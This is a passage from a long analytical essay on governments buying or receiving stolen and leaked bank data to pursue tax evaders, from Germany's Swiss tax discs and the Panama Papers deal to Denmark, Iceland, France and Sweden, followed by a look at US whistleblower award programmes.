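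Later that year someone offered Baden-Württemberg another disc, with data on 250 companies. The seller's claims were doubtful, because the companies had supposedly hidden hundreds of millions of euros in Switzerland yet owed €600 million to €800 million in tax every year. The state government said that it would not buy unlawfully acquired data even if it was genuine. Hans-Ulrich Rülke, who led the FDP in the state parliament, said he saw no reason to buy without a definitive court ruling. Such a ruling could remove Rülke's objection but not the government's.

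The refusal in February only delayed the sale. The federal finance ministry said in early March that it would buy the disc itself if necessary, according to an impatient statement from the Social Democrats' group in the federal parliament. By June the ministry had bought it jointly with Lower Saxony, and Baden-Württemberg's authorities then used the data to prosecute tax evaders.

Nils Schmid, a leading Social Democrat in the state, thought this was hypocritical. He argued that if buying the data was too risky for Baden-Württemberg's officials, the state should give up any revenue when another state bought it.

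Schmid's conclusion does not follow from the legal argument. Any crime would have been in buying the data, and an investigator in Stuttgart who received a file from another authority had not bought it. North Rhine-Westphalia's government said in 2017 that tax offices must examine every sign of a criminal offence. If so, Baden-Württemberg's officials could hardly have ignored evidence that German authorities already held. The courts also treated the legality of a purchase as a separate question from whether the evidence could be used.

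Schmid's charge is a stronger objection to Goll's position. Anyone who thinks the state should not deal with crooks should also object when the federal government does so, but Baden-Württemberg had expressly left the decision to Berlin. A state also gives up much less by refusing when others are likely to buy. Baden-Württemberg was benefiting from the trade before anyone had bought its disc. By late February more people had confessed there than in any other state, presumably because they feared that some German government would buy.

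The refusal did not shrink the market for stolen data either, since the seller still found a buyer. That would have required the other governments to refuse too. Bavaria also rejected purchases until October 2012, according to the question in its parliament, but every other state and the federal government were still free to buy.

Using the data undermined Baden-Württemberg's claim to have stayed out of a dirty trade, though not its refusal to expose its officials to prosecution. Schleswig-Holstein was more consistent on this point, since it regarded tax enforcement as a common task and paid its share.

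### The case for buying and the case against

Norbert Walter-Borjans, North Rhine-Westphalia's Social Democratic finance minister, told a committee of the state parliament in 2012 that the discs had so far been the only effective way to expose hidden money in Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Stolen CDs prove profitable*. This was a stronger argument than Merkel's in 2010, which was about money. Switzerland refused legal assistance in cases that began with stolen data. Walter-Borjans also argued that some Swiss banks had made helping tax evaders part of their business. On this view, a state that declined the discs would have been leaving the evaders alone.

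Supporters also appealed to fairness. They argued, according to the banking journal Kreditwesen (2015), that wealthy Germans profit from the country's infrastructure and markets, and that those who hide money abroad take from everyone else. If courts excluded the bought data, an evader could go unpunished despite solid proof. This is a persuasive reason for using evidence the state already has, but a less persuasive one for paying for evidence, because honest taxpayers may also object when their taxes go to a thief.

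Walter-Borjans also said that his staff had a duty to examine the data that people regularly offered them, the Associated Press reported in *German state to continue buying data on tax cheats*. That duty does not oblige them to pay for the data. Baden-Württemberg, for example, said it would look into the offer of the second disc but ruled out buying it. The duty supports a purchase only if officials cannot get the evidence any other way and paying for it is lawful.

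The police union GdP rejected the comparison of the state to a fence, someone who trades in stolen goods. In *Steuerdaten-CD* (2010), the union's chairman, Konrad Freiberg, argued that the state was trying to solve tax crimes, not to enrich itself from the loot. That is a real difference in purpose, though politicians who defended buying the discs by citing the profits made it less clear.

FDP politicians differed in how strictly they objected. Claudia Winterstein, the party's budget spokeswoman in the federal parliament, said that the state must do without the data if it could not acquire them lawfully, because an unlawful purchase would encourage blackmailers and dealers in stolen goods. Birgit Homburger, another senior FDP politician, told interviewer Jan W. Schäfer that data theft was a crime just like tax evasion and that any purchase had to stand up in court. Homburger's position allowed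 a purchase once the lawyers were satisfied, and Winterstein's did too, at least in principle.

Hanno Kube, the tax law professor quoted earlier, told DW that a Swiss banker who knows German officials will pay a large sum for copied customer data has a reason to copy it. Better legislation would not solve this problem. Peter Hauk, who led the CDU in Baden-Württemberg's parliament, similarly warned that offering tax discs must not become "some kind of popular sport". A bank employee could also copy the records of honest customers along with those of evaders, so it would not be enough for the buyers to reply that every evader on a disc had broken the law too.

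Critics also worried that the purchases would harm public attitudes. Wurz reported that the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a conservative newspaper, complained that the Social Democrats underestimated the damage to people's sense of justice when the state happily did business with data thieves. Roger Köppel, a conservative Swiss commentator who called himself a friend of the German rule of law, found it depressing that the state dealt in stolen goods. This harm is hard to measure. When an opposition party asked in 2013 whether the discs had improved taxpayers' morale by deterring evasion, the federal government had no information on that either.

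The ministry of Wolfgang Schäuble, the federal finance minister, bought the €185,000 disc and told the states in five cases that it had no objection to their plans. He is sometimes counted among the opponents because he called random purchases a "crutch" in 2012. He wanted a treaty that would tax all German money in Switzerland, including that of people whose data nobody happened to steal. That is the best argument against relying on discs, but it does not rule out buying one while no treaty exists.

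### Arrest warrants and the failed treaty

At the end of March 2012, news broke that Switzerland had issued arrest warrants for three North Rhine-Westphalian tax inspectors over the Credit Suisse disc. The Swiss attorney general's office accused them of economic espionage. PRI (2012) reported that the office had a "concrete suspicion" that Germany had given specific orders to spy on the bank. The inspectors risked arrest if they entered Switzerland.

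If that suspicion was right, it matters more than the price of the disc, because the German courts assumed that the thieves had acted unprompted. But a warrant does not prove the accusation, and the state government insisted that all its sellers had approached it themselves.

DW's *Tax row escalates* reports that Hannelore Kraft, North Rhine-Westphalia's premier, was outraged and said the inspectors had only been doing their duty. Eurasia Review's *Germany Denies Strained Swiss Relations* reports that another Social Democrat, Thomas Oppermann, wanted the federal government to decorate them. The state was due to hold an election six weeks later. The warrants also made the purchases less transparent, because the state government refused to publish details in September 2012, citing its duty to protect its inspectors.

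Schäuble saw no connection between the warrants and the tax treaty he was trying to save, which Germany and Switzerland had signed in 2011. Under the treaty, owners of undeclared German money in Switzerland would have paid a one-off charge of 21 to 41 per cent, and in return they would have stayed anonymous and escaped prosecution. The Swiss side would then have taxed future income from the accounts at 26.4 per cent.

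Germany also declared in the treaty that its tax authorities would not "actively" try to acquire stolen customer data. Switzerland regarded an end to the purchases as a condition of the deal, according to DW's *Germany targets tax evaders* (2012). When the Coutts purchase became public that July, Schäuble said the text would not stop Germany from accepting or paying for a disc that someone offered. The Swiss finance minister, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, disagreed and suspected that the Social Democrats had bought the disc as a political tactic.

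The Social Democrats and Greens considered the treaty too lenient, and Walter-Borjans compared its loopholes to barn doors. The two parties had enough votes to block it in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and did so on 23 November 2012. The discs were probably not the only cause, because critics would have objected anyway to a treaty that let evaders pay and stay anonymous. But the Coutts case gave Walter-Borjans fresh evidence that the problem was large, and the treaty might have cut off his state's source of information.

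An international standard for the automatic exchange of account information took effect in Switzerland in 2017. Bethmann and Kvasnicka argue that buying data, or just threatening to, can push a tax haven into such agreements and keep it there. The German treaty supports this only weakly, because the purchases annoyed the Swiss government and the agreement they might have strengthened never took effect.

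### What the purchases brought in

In Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Volumen der Steuerhinterziehung in NRW* (2016), the state government estimated its extra revenue at about €2.3 billion:

| Source of revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Confessions (estimate) | About €1,200 million |
| Fines on companies | €704 million |
| Extra tax from analysing the discs | €300 million |
| Payments in return for dropping criminal cases | €74 million |
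| Payments as a condition of probation | €18.7 million |
| Criminal fines | €9.7 million |

Fines on companies brought in more than twice as much as back taxes from the people on the discs. Credit Suisse alone paid German authorities €150 million in 2011, according to Private Banker International. The state also claimed that Germany as a whole gained more than €6 billion in extra revenue, but Bethmann and Kvasnicka point out that this figure covers confessions of every kind, including those about money inside Germany.

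The discs were weaker as evidence against individuals, at least early on. By September 2012 prosecutors had opened investigations against at least 3,413 North Rhine-Westphalians. They had finished about 900 of these, and had dropped 709 because they could not prove an offence. Only eleven people had received criminal fines. Prosecutors may have finished the weak cases first, so the final share of cases that led to a penalty was probably higher.

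More than half of the claimed revenue came from confessions, so it matters whether the purchases really caused them. Some people would have confessed anyway. Bethmann and Kvasnicka tried to estimate how many by using monthly counts of confessions linked to Swiss banks in North Rhine-Westphalia from January 2010 to November 2015. They recorded when the press first reported each of ten purchases, which fell in eight different months, and asked whether confessions rose afterwards by more than the general trend would predict. In simplified form, their model is

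log(confessions in month t + 1) = year effect + trend + Σ βⱼ × (1 if news broke j months before t, otherwise 0) + error

The trend can curve, because confessions fell after early 2010 and rose again from 2013. Each β measures how far confessions departed from the trend at a given distance from the news. A β of 1.265 means that confessions were e^1.265, or about 3.5, times as high as they would otherwise have been, an increase of 254 per cent.

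| Time relative to the news | β | Change in confessions | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month before | 0.300 | +35% | No |
| Same month | 0.435 | +54% | Only weakly |
| One month after | 1.265 | +254% | Yes |
| Two months after | 1.138 | +212% | Yes |
| Three months after | 0.837 | +131% | Yes |
| Four months after | 0.788 | +120% | Yes |
| Five months after | 0.268 | +31% | No |

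Bethmann and Kvasnicka attribute a total of 11,298 confessions to the purchases, about half of the 22,487 made in the period. At the finance ministry's average of €51,000 per confession, these come to €576 million. Substituting this for the ministry's €1.2 billion lowers the total in the state's own accounts from €2.3 billion to about €1.7 billion. The lower total is still more than eighty times the net price of the discs, though this comparison leaves out the cost of the investigators.

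The timing fits the idea that news of a purchase frightened people into confessing. Confessions came sooner when the press had named a bank, as expected if that bank's customers felt in immediate danger. Google searches in Germany for the term for voluntary disclosure rose in the month of the news and faded sooner than the confessions. The pattern held when the economists excluded the first seven months, which included the biggest surge, and when they accounted for the treaty's failure. That failure may also have prompted confessions from people who had been waiting for an anonymous settlement, but the evidence for this is weaker.

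There was no proper comparison group, however. North Rhine-Westphalia shared its data with the other states, so evaders everywhere had reason to worry, and no other state published comparable counts. The estimate rests on only eight months of news, so a prominent tax case in one of them could distort it. Some reports of purchases also covered raids. The newspaper article behind the April 2013 entry, for example, was about searches that followed a purchase, so the estimate may partly measure fear of the police. Some people may also have confessed earlier than planned, in which case part of the €576 million would have arrived anyway.

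The study also seems to list some discs as North Rhine-Westphalia's that others bought. Its source for the purchase reported on 9 June 2010 is an article headlined "Bund und Niedersachsen kaufen Steuer-CD" ("Federal government and Lower Saxony buy tax CD"), and the April 2013 purchase was probably Rhineland-Palatinate's. This hardly affects the estimate of how residents reacted, since a disc bought by any German government could expose them. But it weakens the comparison of the whole €576 million with North Rhine-Westphalia's costs alone.

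An earlier study by the economist Dominika Langenmayr implied that Germany gained more than €11 billion from the 2010 purchase. Bethmann and Kvasnicka consider this implausible because total self-reported income tax rose by only €4.7 billion that year. Their own estimate is much more believable, and even if it were ten times too high, the gain would still have covered the price of the discs.

### Whether earlier payments led to later thefts

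No public evidence links any of the Swiss thefts to an earlier payment. In 2013 members of the federal parliament asked the government whether more purchases would encourage people to obtain data illegally. The government replied that it had no information and that any answer would be pure speculation, even though its finance ministry had approved five purchases.

North Rhine-Westphalia's government was more confident in 2017, saying its checks had shown that every seller had acted alone, with no sign of organised crime. It said it would reject an offer from a gang. But it also said that the sellers had approached it anonymously and that it did not know who was behind the sales. It is hard to see how officials could be sure that anonymous sellers were unconnected, and a reward can motivate a lone bank employee as well as a gang.

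By early 2010, two years after the press had reported what Heinrich Kieber received for the Liechtenstein records, sellers had offered German governments at least three discs, according to Schäfer. More offers followed. This is what one would expect if Kube's argument is right, but more offers do not necessarily mean more thefts. Someone who had already copied data, perhaps out of anger at an employer, could have learned from the Kieber case that a government might buy it. Money was also not always the only motive. A spokeswoman for the Münster prosecutors said that the seller of the first Julius Bär disc had given the payment to charity.

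To judge whether earlier payments prompted the thefts, a researcher would need to know when each seller copied the data and whether the seller already knew of those payments. A theft before February 2008 could not have been a response to the news about Kieber. A run of thefts soon after each reported purchase would be strong evidence for Kube's view. North Rhine-Westphalia may not know these dates, and it withholds details of the sales to protect the sellers.

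## How other countries treated stolen and leaked tax records

The people who sold the Swiss discs have mostly stayed silent, but a later seller of tax records has described how earlier payments influenced the sale. The records were the Panama Papers, about 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up companies in tax havens. A source gave them to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung for free in 2015, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) coordinated the reporting that began in April 2016. Someone who claims to be that source later sued Germany. In the complaint, which appears in Tax Notes' *John Doe Files Suit to Collect From Germany for Panama Papers* (2023), the claimant says they decided to sell the documents knowing that Germany had paid for similar data. If this is true, the earlier payments helped bring about the sale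 but not the leak, which had already happened.

Like Germany, Denmark and Iceland bought records. France used stolen files without any known payment, and Sweden turned down an offer. Switzerland prosecuted a man who took files from one of its banks, and Swiss courts refused to help France use them.

### Denmark's purchase of Panama Papers data

Denmark had decided in advance how to handle such offers. In May 2010, seven parties agreed that the tax minister could accept them and pay, deciding case by case. The agreement covered only data from places that would not have given Denmark bank information on 1 January 2008, so it did not let officials buy information they could have formally requested.

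In the summer of 2016 an anonymous seller offered the Danish tax authority, SKAT, information on 320 cases. Lauritzen and Hvas (2016) told parliament in *Orientering om køb af data i Panama komplekset* that the material probably concerned 500 to 600 taxpayers. SKAT had already examined a free sample and judged it good enough to start investigations. Karsten Lauritzen, the tax minister, consulted other parties before he let SKAT negotiate. SKAT reviewed the material itself before paying, according to Fox News' *Danes receive Panama Papers data to fight tax dodging*. An official quoted in The Local's *Denmark pays for Panama Papers data on own citizens* (2016) said its quality matched the sample.

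Early press reports put the price at around 9 million kroner, and SKAT then said it was almost 6 million. The official figure is now 6.4 million kroner, according to Skattestyrelsen's *Arbejdet med Panama Papers resulterer i skattereguleringer for knap 1 mia. kr* (2021).

The Danish purchase caused less political conflict than the German ones. A broad majority of the parties supported it, according to Lauritzen and Jacobsen (2017). Lauritzen told parliament that buying leaked information always raised questions of principle and that SKAT should be reluctant to do it. He also admitted that dealing with an anonymous seller was risky, DW reported. Critics in Denmark and abroad objected that payment encourages theft, according to *The Panama Papers*, an article in the Inter-American Law Review. Hanno Kube had made the same objection in Germany. Checking a sample does not answer this objection,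 because although it protects the buyer from worthless data, it also makes good stolen data easier to sell.

By January 2021 the Danish authorities had made 238 decisions about 115 people and 83 companies. These raised taxable income by 983 million kroner, and the tax potentially due, including interest, was 433 million. Taxpayers had so far paid 131 million, about twenty times the price of the data, before counting the cost of the investigators. Appeals and bankruptcies could still reduce the rest.

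In March 2017 Lauritzen (2017) told the Danish parliament that he had rejected another seller's data on tax havens. SKAT believed the data came from a database it already knew from extracts that a foreign authority had sent. It had found those extracts too weak to start any cases. Lauritzen said SKAT's starting point was not to pay.

### Iceland's purchase and the ministers in the files

Iceland's tax investigators were offered offshore data in 2014. Before a series of information-exchange agreements, they had almost no way to check who owned companies in low-tax jurisdictions, according to the Government of Iceland's *Iceland's participation in international actions to prevent tax evasion* (2016). Ministers promised to support the purchase, and the supplementary budget for 2015 authorised it. Iceland Monitor's *German Federal Bureau of Investigation passes information on former PM* (2017)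 reported a price of 37 million Icelandic krónur.

The prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, had said it was unclear whether getting the data would be "realistic and useful", but that he trusted the tax officials to decide. ICIJ later reported that the files included offshore companies linked to him and at least two other leading members of his government, which the public did not know at the time. In March 2016, the finance minister, Bjarni Benediktsson, and the home affairs minister, Ólöf Nordal, had to explain their links to offshore companies, according to Iceland Monitor's *Iceland government ministers on tax haven list* (2016). Gunnlaugsson resigned that April after mass protests.

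The politicians deciding whether to fund the purchase had a personal interest in the decision, although appearing in such files does not prove tax evasion and Gunnlaugsson's doubts may have been sincere. Denmark's practice of consulting other parties gives some protection against such conflicts of interest, since an opposition party can at least ask why a minister wants to refuse.

It is hard to say how much tax Iceland gained from buying the data. An official inquiry estimated that offshore accounts had cost the country between 2.8 billion and 6.5 billion krónur a year from 2006 to 2014, according to The Express Tribune's *Panama Papers come back to haunt Iceland politics*. The data cost about 1.3 per cent of the lower figure, so recovering that share of one year's losses would have covered the price. That makes the purchase look like a sensible risk, but it does not show that Iceland gained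 more than it spent.

In 2017 German authorities sent Iceland a larger set of the same documents. Iceland's director of tax investigations, Bryndís Kristjánsdóttir, said it contained essentially the same information that Iceland had bought. Even if Iceland had refused to buy the information in 2015, it would probably have received it two years later.

### The German police's €5 million deal

Germany's federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), bought a set of the Panama Papers for €5 million, according to DW's *German investigators in possession of Panama Papers* (2017). Newspapers had been writing about the papers for more than a year by then but had not released the documents themselves.

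Most of what is known about the bargaining comes from the claimant's complaint, which no court has tested. According to the complaint, the claimant first supplied data on three companies that the BKA had chosen. The BKA then bought one eighth of the documents for €625,000 to examine before deciding whether to buy the rest. In June 2017 the claimant handed over an encrypted hard drive, but gave the BKA the password only after receiving another €4.375 million. Each step limited what one side could lose if the other cheated.

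The parties also allegedly agreed on a share of the proceeds. If R is the amount Germany recovered because of the documents, the total payment would be

€5 million + 10% × (R − €50 million), if R is above €50 million

and only €5 million otherwise. The deal thus combined a purchase with something like an American award, and the claimant had in fact cited the American tax authority's whistleblower programme during the talks. The fixed part protected the seller if the documents brought in little, and the percentage meant that Germany would pay more only if it had already collected a large sum.

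The two sides then disagreed about R.

| Who did the counting | Amount recovered | Extra payment due under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| BKA, 2021 | €13.5 million | None |
| Hesse's finance minister, 2021 | About €72 million | About €2.2 million |
| ICIJ, 2021 | $195.7 million | About $13.6 million |

The claimant demanded nearly $14.6 million. Even if ICIJ's figure is correct, that is slightly too much, because the complaint subtracts $50 million instead of the €50 million in the formula.

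The disagreement is mostly about causation. The BKA counted only money that came "causally and exclusively" from the Panama Papers, but the letter attached to the complaint, on BKA paper, requires only "a causal relationship". Investigators often combine a document showing who owns a company with bank records from elsewhere, so an exclusive test would leave out many cases in which the documents were essential. The claimant has the better argument on the wording of the letter.

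The German authorities could not easily have produced a reliable total to settle the matter. Hesse's minister said other authorities did not have to report their results to the central team. In November 2025 the federal government told parliament that it did not know how much extra tax or how many convictions the papers had produced, because the states do not report what prompted a case (Deutscher Bundestag, *Verfahrensstände der Aufarbeitung zu Panama-, Paradise- und Pandora Papers*). A government that promises insiders a percentage of the money it recovers needs to track recoveries from the start.

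A magistrate judge in New York decided that the claimant could not pursue the lawsuit while hiding their name from the court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alleged Panama Papers Leaker May Not Sue in Federal Court*. Law360's *Doe v. The Federal Republic of Germany et al* (2023) shows that the claimant said disclosure would endanger their life and was still fighting the decision in May 2024. An anonymous seller may therefore have no practical way to enforce a deal. Jennifer Gibson of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said in ICIJ's *Plaintiff seeks to anonymously sue Germany for alleged breach of contract* that Germany should set up a transparent reward programme if it wants to pay people.

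The purchase also helped the police in ways that R does not include. DW reported that by 2018 the BKA's special unit had passed on data in response to about 50 requests, and 275 German investigations were under way. The journalists' stories could have prompted some of these investigations. Other sellers also kept coming to Germany. Hesse later bought 10.4 million documents from another leak, the Pandora Papers, for an undisclosed sum, according to ICIJ's *German state buys Pandora Papers data, invites authorities to investigate*.

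### How France obtained the HSBC files

Hervé Falciani was a computer specialist at HSBC's private bank in Geneva. ICIJ reported that, according to Swiss prosecutors, he left in 2008 with 13,619 client files, covering about three quarters of the bank's active accounts. Swissinfo's *HSBC and Falciani* reports that, according to the indictment, he tried to sell the data in Lebanon in May 2008 and then offered it to foreign governments. Falciani calls himself a whistleblower, but that is hard to reconcile with the Lebanese trip, if the prosecutors have described it correctly, because a bank in Beirut had no power to prosecute French tax evaders.

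French tax officials received five DVDs of HSBC data in December 2008, according to a parliamentary report summarised in Swissinfo's *HSBC list reveals some of its secrets*. The following month, at Switzerland's request, French police searched the family home of the leaker, Hervé Falciani, and seized his computer. Switzerland wanted the files back, but the French prosecutor Éric de Montgolfier obtained a copy through the search and decided to investigate the bank's clients. He later said that he had "laundered" the data, according to Sept's *Eric de Montgolfier*, apparently meaning that the seizure had turned stolen files into ordinary evidence.

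France is not known to have paid Falciani. But it refused to extradite him once it realised what the data could reveal, and he lived there under protection, according to The Guardian's *The origin of the leak*.

In 2010 France began passing the files to other governments. ICIJ's *Banking giant HSBC sheltered murky cash* lists the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Italy, Greece, India, Belgium and Argentina among the recipients. Britain mostly avoided criminal trials, which it considered difficult to win, and had collected £135 million in tax, interest and penalties by early 2015, according to Fortune's *Report accuses HSBC of helping wealthy clients dodge taxes* (2015). ICIJ found that France had recovered nearly $260 million by the end of 2022 and Belgium more than $171 million by 2025.

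Even free data took a lot of work. The French parliamentary report described nearly 3,000 secret accounts holding up to $5 billion, but also years of delay, partly because tax officials and prosecutors disagreed about who was responsible for what.

### Swiss charges and the refusal to help France

Switzerland treated the HSBC files as stolen property throughout. According to ICIJ, its attorney general charged Falciani in December 2014, saying he had intended to profit from the files. A Swiss court later sentenced him. The Swiss authorities also obtained most of the money Germany had paid for the Credit Suisse disc. A seller who stays within reach of Swiss law can therefore be imprisoned and lose the payment.

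France's acquisition of the files infuriated the Swiss government and threatened a new tax agreement between the two countries. To settle the dispute, France gave Switzerland copies of the data and agreed not to ask for its help in pursuing anyone based on the stolen information, Swissinfo reported.

In 2014 the Swiss tax administration agreed to a French request for information about a couple with links to the Falciani data. The Federal Administrative Court blocked this in 2015, and Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Tribunal, upheld that decision in 2017, as Le News' *Swiss federal tribunal refuses to help French tax authorities* (2017) reports. The judges refused because the request related to information obtained through acts punishable under Swiss law.

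The ruling made stolen Swiss data less useful to any government that needed Swiss help to use it, because a stolen client list is often out of date or incomplete. Such a list may show that someone had an account in 2006 but not what happened to the money afterwards. Without current records from the bank, a foreign tax office has to get a confession or find other proof.

Switzerland's position was consistent but also convenient, because the exposed bank did business in Geneva and the unpaid tax was owed to other countries. Switzerland's refusal to help cost the French treasury money, at little or no expense to its own.

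### Why Sweden declined

Soon after the Panama Papers stories appeared, someone offered Sweden's tax agency, Skatteverket, the underlying documents about Swedes, and it refused to buy them. Swedish courts had already ruled that tax authorities could use documents leaked from a bank or company without permission. But the agency explained in *Panamaläckan* (2024) that it thought actively paying for documents that someone had spread in breach of a promise of secrecy was "a step too far".

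Its investigators had to work from ICIJ's public database, which listed names and companies but did not include the documents. They asked the journalists for the documents but did not get them. The agency compares the work to doing a jigsaw puzzle without knowing how many pieces there are or what picture they make. Staff sent requests to many other countries, and some refused to answer.

In 2020 Germany sent Sweden a disc with more than a million files from the Panama Papers and a later leak at the same law firm. The investigators found 297 people in the files, half of whom they had never investigated. Only about 70 of this half were still registered as living in Sweden, and much of the information concerned tax years too old to reopen. Some of those years were probably already too old in 2016, but the four-year delay can only have made the problem worse.

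Sweden bought nothing but still recovered a great deal from the leak. By May 2024, Skatteverket had raised income tax by about 3 billion kronor for around a hundred people and companies. ICIJ put the money Sweden recovered at more than $237 million, far more than Denmark had collected by 2021. The comparison is rough because a few very rich taxpayers could account for much of the difference and the Swedish total covers three more years.

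### Does it matter whether a state pays?

Skatteverket's distinction between using leaked documents and paying for them is reasonable, but its importance depends on why someone objects to using stolen data. It matters a lot to someone who, like Kube, worries about future thefts, but not to a bank customer who objects to officials reading private records.

A country that shelters a fugitive also rewards him and makes theft more attractive, and Falciani may have valued French protection more than a fee. But protection mainly spares leakers punishment, while €5 million can leave a seller much better off than before. Protection also helps people who leak for moral reasons and would never ask for money.

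Who makes the first approach seems less important. The claimant in the Panama Papers case says the BKA contacted them, which German courts might regard as more active than accepting an unsolicited disc. But the documents had left the law firm well over a year earlier, so the approach could not have caused that theft. Publicity about the payment could encourage another theft, whoever made the first approach.

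Accepting data that another government has paid for is harder to judge. Sweden did not pay for the German disc in 2020, or for the Liechtenstein data on about a hundred Swedes that it received in 2008, so it did not directly reward the thieves. But like Baden-Württemberg, it benefited from purchases of a kind it had refused to make itself. Using the disc was defensible because sending it back would not have undone the theft or the payment. It would be harder to defend using such data if Sweden came to rely on Germany to keep buying it.

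Receiving stolen bank records without paying for them did little to protect a government from a quarrel with Switzerland. France apparently paid nothing and still faced Swiss anger, a threatened treaty and a court that refused to help. Switzerland did seek the arrest of German tax inspectors, but it accused them of ordering espionage, which is more serious than paying for files someone has already taken. In both disputes, the Swiss were angry mainly that foreign officials were using stolen records. The distinction between buying and receiving still has some moral weight, because payment creates an incentive to steal.

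### What separates payers from refusers

Legal tradition does not explain the pattern well. German and Swedish courts both generally let authorities use evidence that someone else took unlawfully, yet German governments paid repeatedly and Sweden declined. The amount of tax at stake does not explain it well either, because Sweden recovered more from the Panama Papers than Denmark did.

Banking interests help explain Switzerland's behaviour, but not the differences among the other countries. Iceland bought files that embarrassed its own ministers. Skatteverket audited several banks after Swedish television reported that foreign subsidiaries of large Swedish banks had helped set up companies for 300 to 400 Swedish clients, so it does not seem to have refused the documents in order to protect the banks.

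Political approval may matter more. Denmark's tax minister had a cross-party agreement behind him, and Iceland's investigators had a budget that authorised the purchase. The Swedish agency, Skatteverket, says it made the decision itself. Officials who would have to defend a payment to a thief without that backing have good reason to be cautious, especially if they expect another country to buy the data and share it.

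## American award programmes and Britain's objections to them

Congress has promised payments to whistleblowers by statute, so American officials do not need to find political backing for each one. Separate programmes cover securities law, tax and fraud against the government. British financial regulators examined this model in 2014 and rejected it. Britain's tax authority adopted much of it in 2025, and the government now wants the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, to do the same.

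### From a tip to an SEC award

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower sends the agency a tip and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer represents them. The tip must be voluntary, so it has to arrive before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the whistleblower about the subject.

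SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. The whistleblower can earn an award only if staff use the information to open a case or advance an existing one. If the case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim. Staff send each claimant a preliminary decision. The claimant can contest it, and the SEC's commissioners then issue a final order. A claimant who gets nothing can appeal to a federal court within 30 days. A successful claimant cannot appeal against the amount if it falls between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected.

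Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed an award of 30 per cent of the penalties collected when it expects the award to be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against them. A whistleblower can therefore earn less from a bigger case. If the SEC collects $12 million, the presumed award is $3.6 million. If it collects $20 million, 30 per cent would be $6 million, so the presumption no longer applies and the award could be as low as 10 per cent, or $2 million.

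Where the presumption does not apply, the SEC pays more for important information, for help during the investigation and for using the company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who unreasonably delayed reporting, took part in the wrongdoing or interfered with internal reporting. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement in the wrongdoing and none for interference.

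### Why awards fell in 2025

| Fiscal year | Tips | Of which from two prolific people | People given awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | About 7,000 | 68 | Nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |

The total for tips in 2024 comes from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* pointed out that tips from everyone except the two prolific people had levelled off at about 11,000 in 2023 and 2024. Counted the same way, tips rose by more than a third in 2025, to about 15,000, while payments shrank.

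In its annual report, the SEC did not explain the fall, but it complained that frivolous claims drain resources and slow the review of better ones. It permanently barred five claimants, which it can do to anyone who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. But frivolous claims explain delay better than they explain the fall in 2025, because the SEC gave awards to almost the same number of people as the year before, while the average award dropped from about $5.4 million to $1.25 million.

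Part of the drop is chance. According to Phillips & Cohen, the 2024 total included about $98 million shared by two whistleblowers. Without them, the average for 2024 would have been about $3.5 million, still much higher than in 2025. Outten & Golden (2026), another law firm, linked the slowdown to a 17 per cent cut in SEC staff and to the new administration's priorities. It attributed this explanation to the annual report, but the report mentions neither factor. Fewer staff could slow claims. New enforcement priorities should take longer to affect awards, since most awards follow cases that began years earlier.

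The SEC had enough money to pay awards. Its award fund, which comes from penalties on wrongdoers, paid out about $170 million during the year, roughly $110 million of it for awards from earlier years, and still held about $319 million at the end of the year.

The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, published by the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people. The site described the average award as historically low, but its own figures give a mean of about $3.5 million, higher than in 2025. It may mean that most awards were small and a few large ones raised the mean.

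### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower start the case. Congress passed it in 1863, during the Civil War, to stop suppliers cheating the Union army. Today it covers most ways of defrauding the federal government, such as billing a public health programme for treatment that nobody received, but it does not cover tax.

The whistleblower files a lawsuit in the government's name, and the court keeps it secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. The secrecy often lasts for years. If the department takes over the case and wins or settles, the whistleblower gets 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and get 25 to 30 per cent if the case succeeds. A defendant that loses generally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A company that overcharged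 the government by $5 million could owe $15 million before penalties, and a 20 per cent share of that would be $3 million.

Whistleblowers filed 979 lawsuits under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2024. The government obtained more than $2.9 billion from settlements and judgments under the Act that year, over $2.4 billion of it in cases that whistleblowers had started.

The main advantage over the SEC's programme is that officials cannot end a case by ignoring it. An SEC whistleblower whose tip nobody reads has no award to claim and no case to bring. The disadvantage is that a private person with a financial interest can use the government's power to sue. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held this unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had earlier upheld it.

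### Bradley Birkenfeld's prison sentence and $104 million

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Geneva, helped rich Americans hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. In 2007 he approached the Justice Department and described how UBS bankers recruited American clients and concealed their accounts. He also spoke to the SEC, the IRS and a Senate subcommittee. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and hand over some clients' names to avoid prosecution. Later that year it agreed to provide details of about 4,450 accounts.

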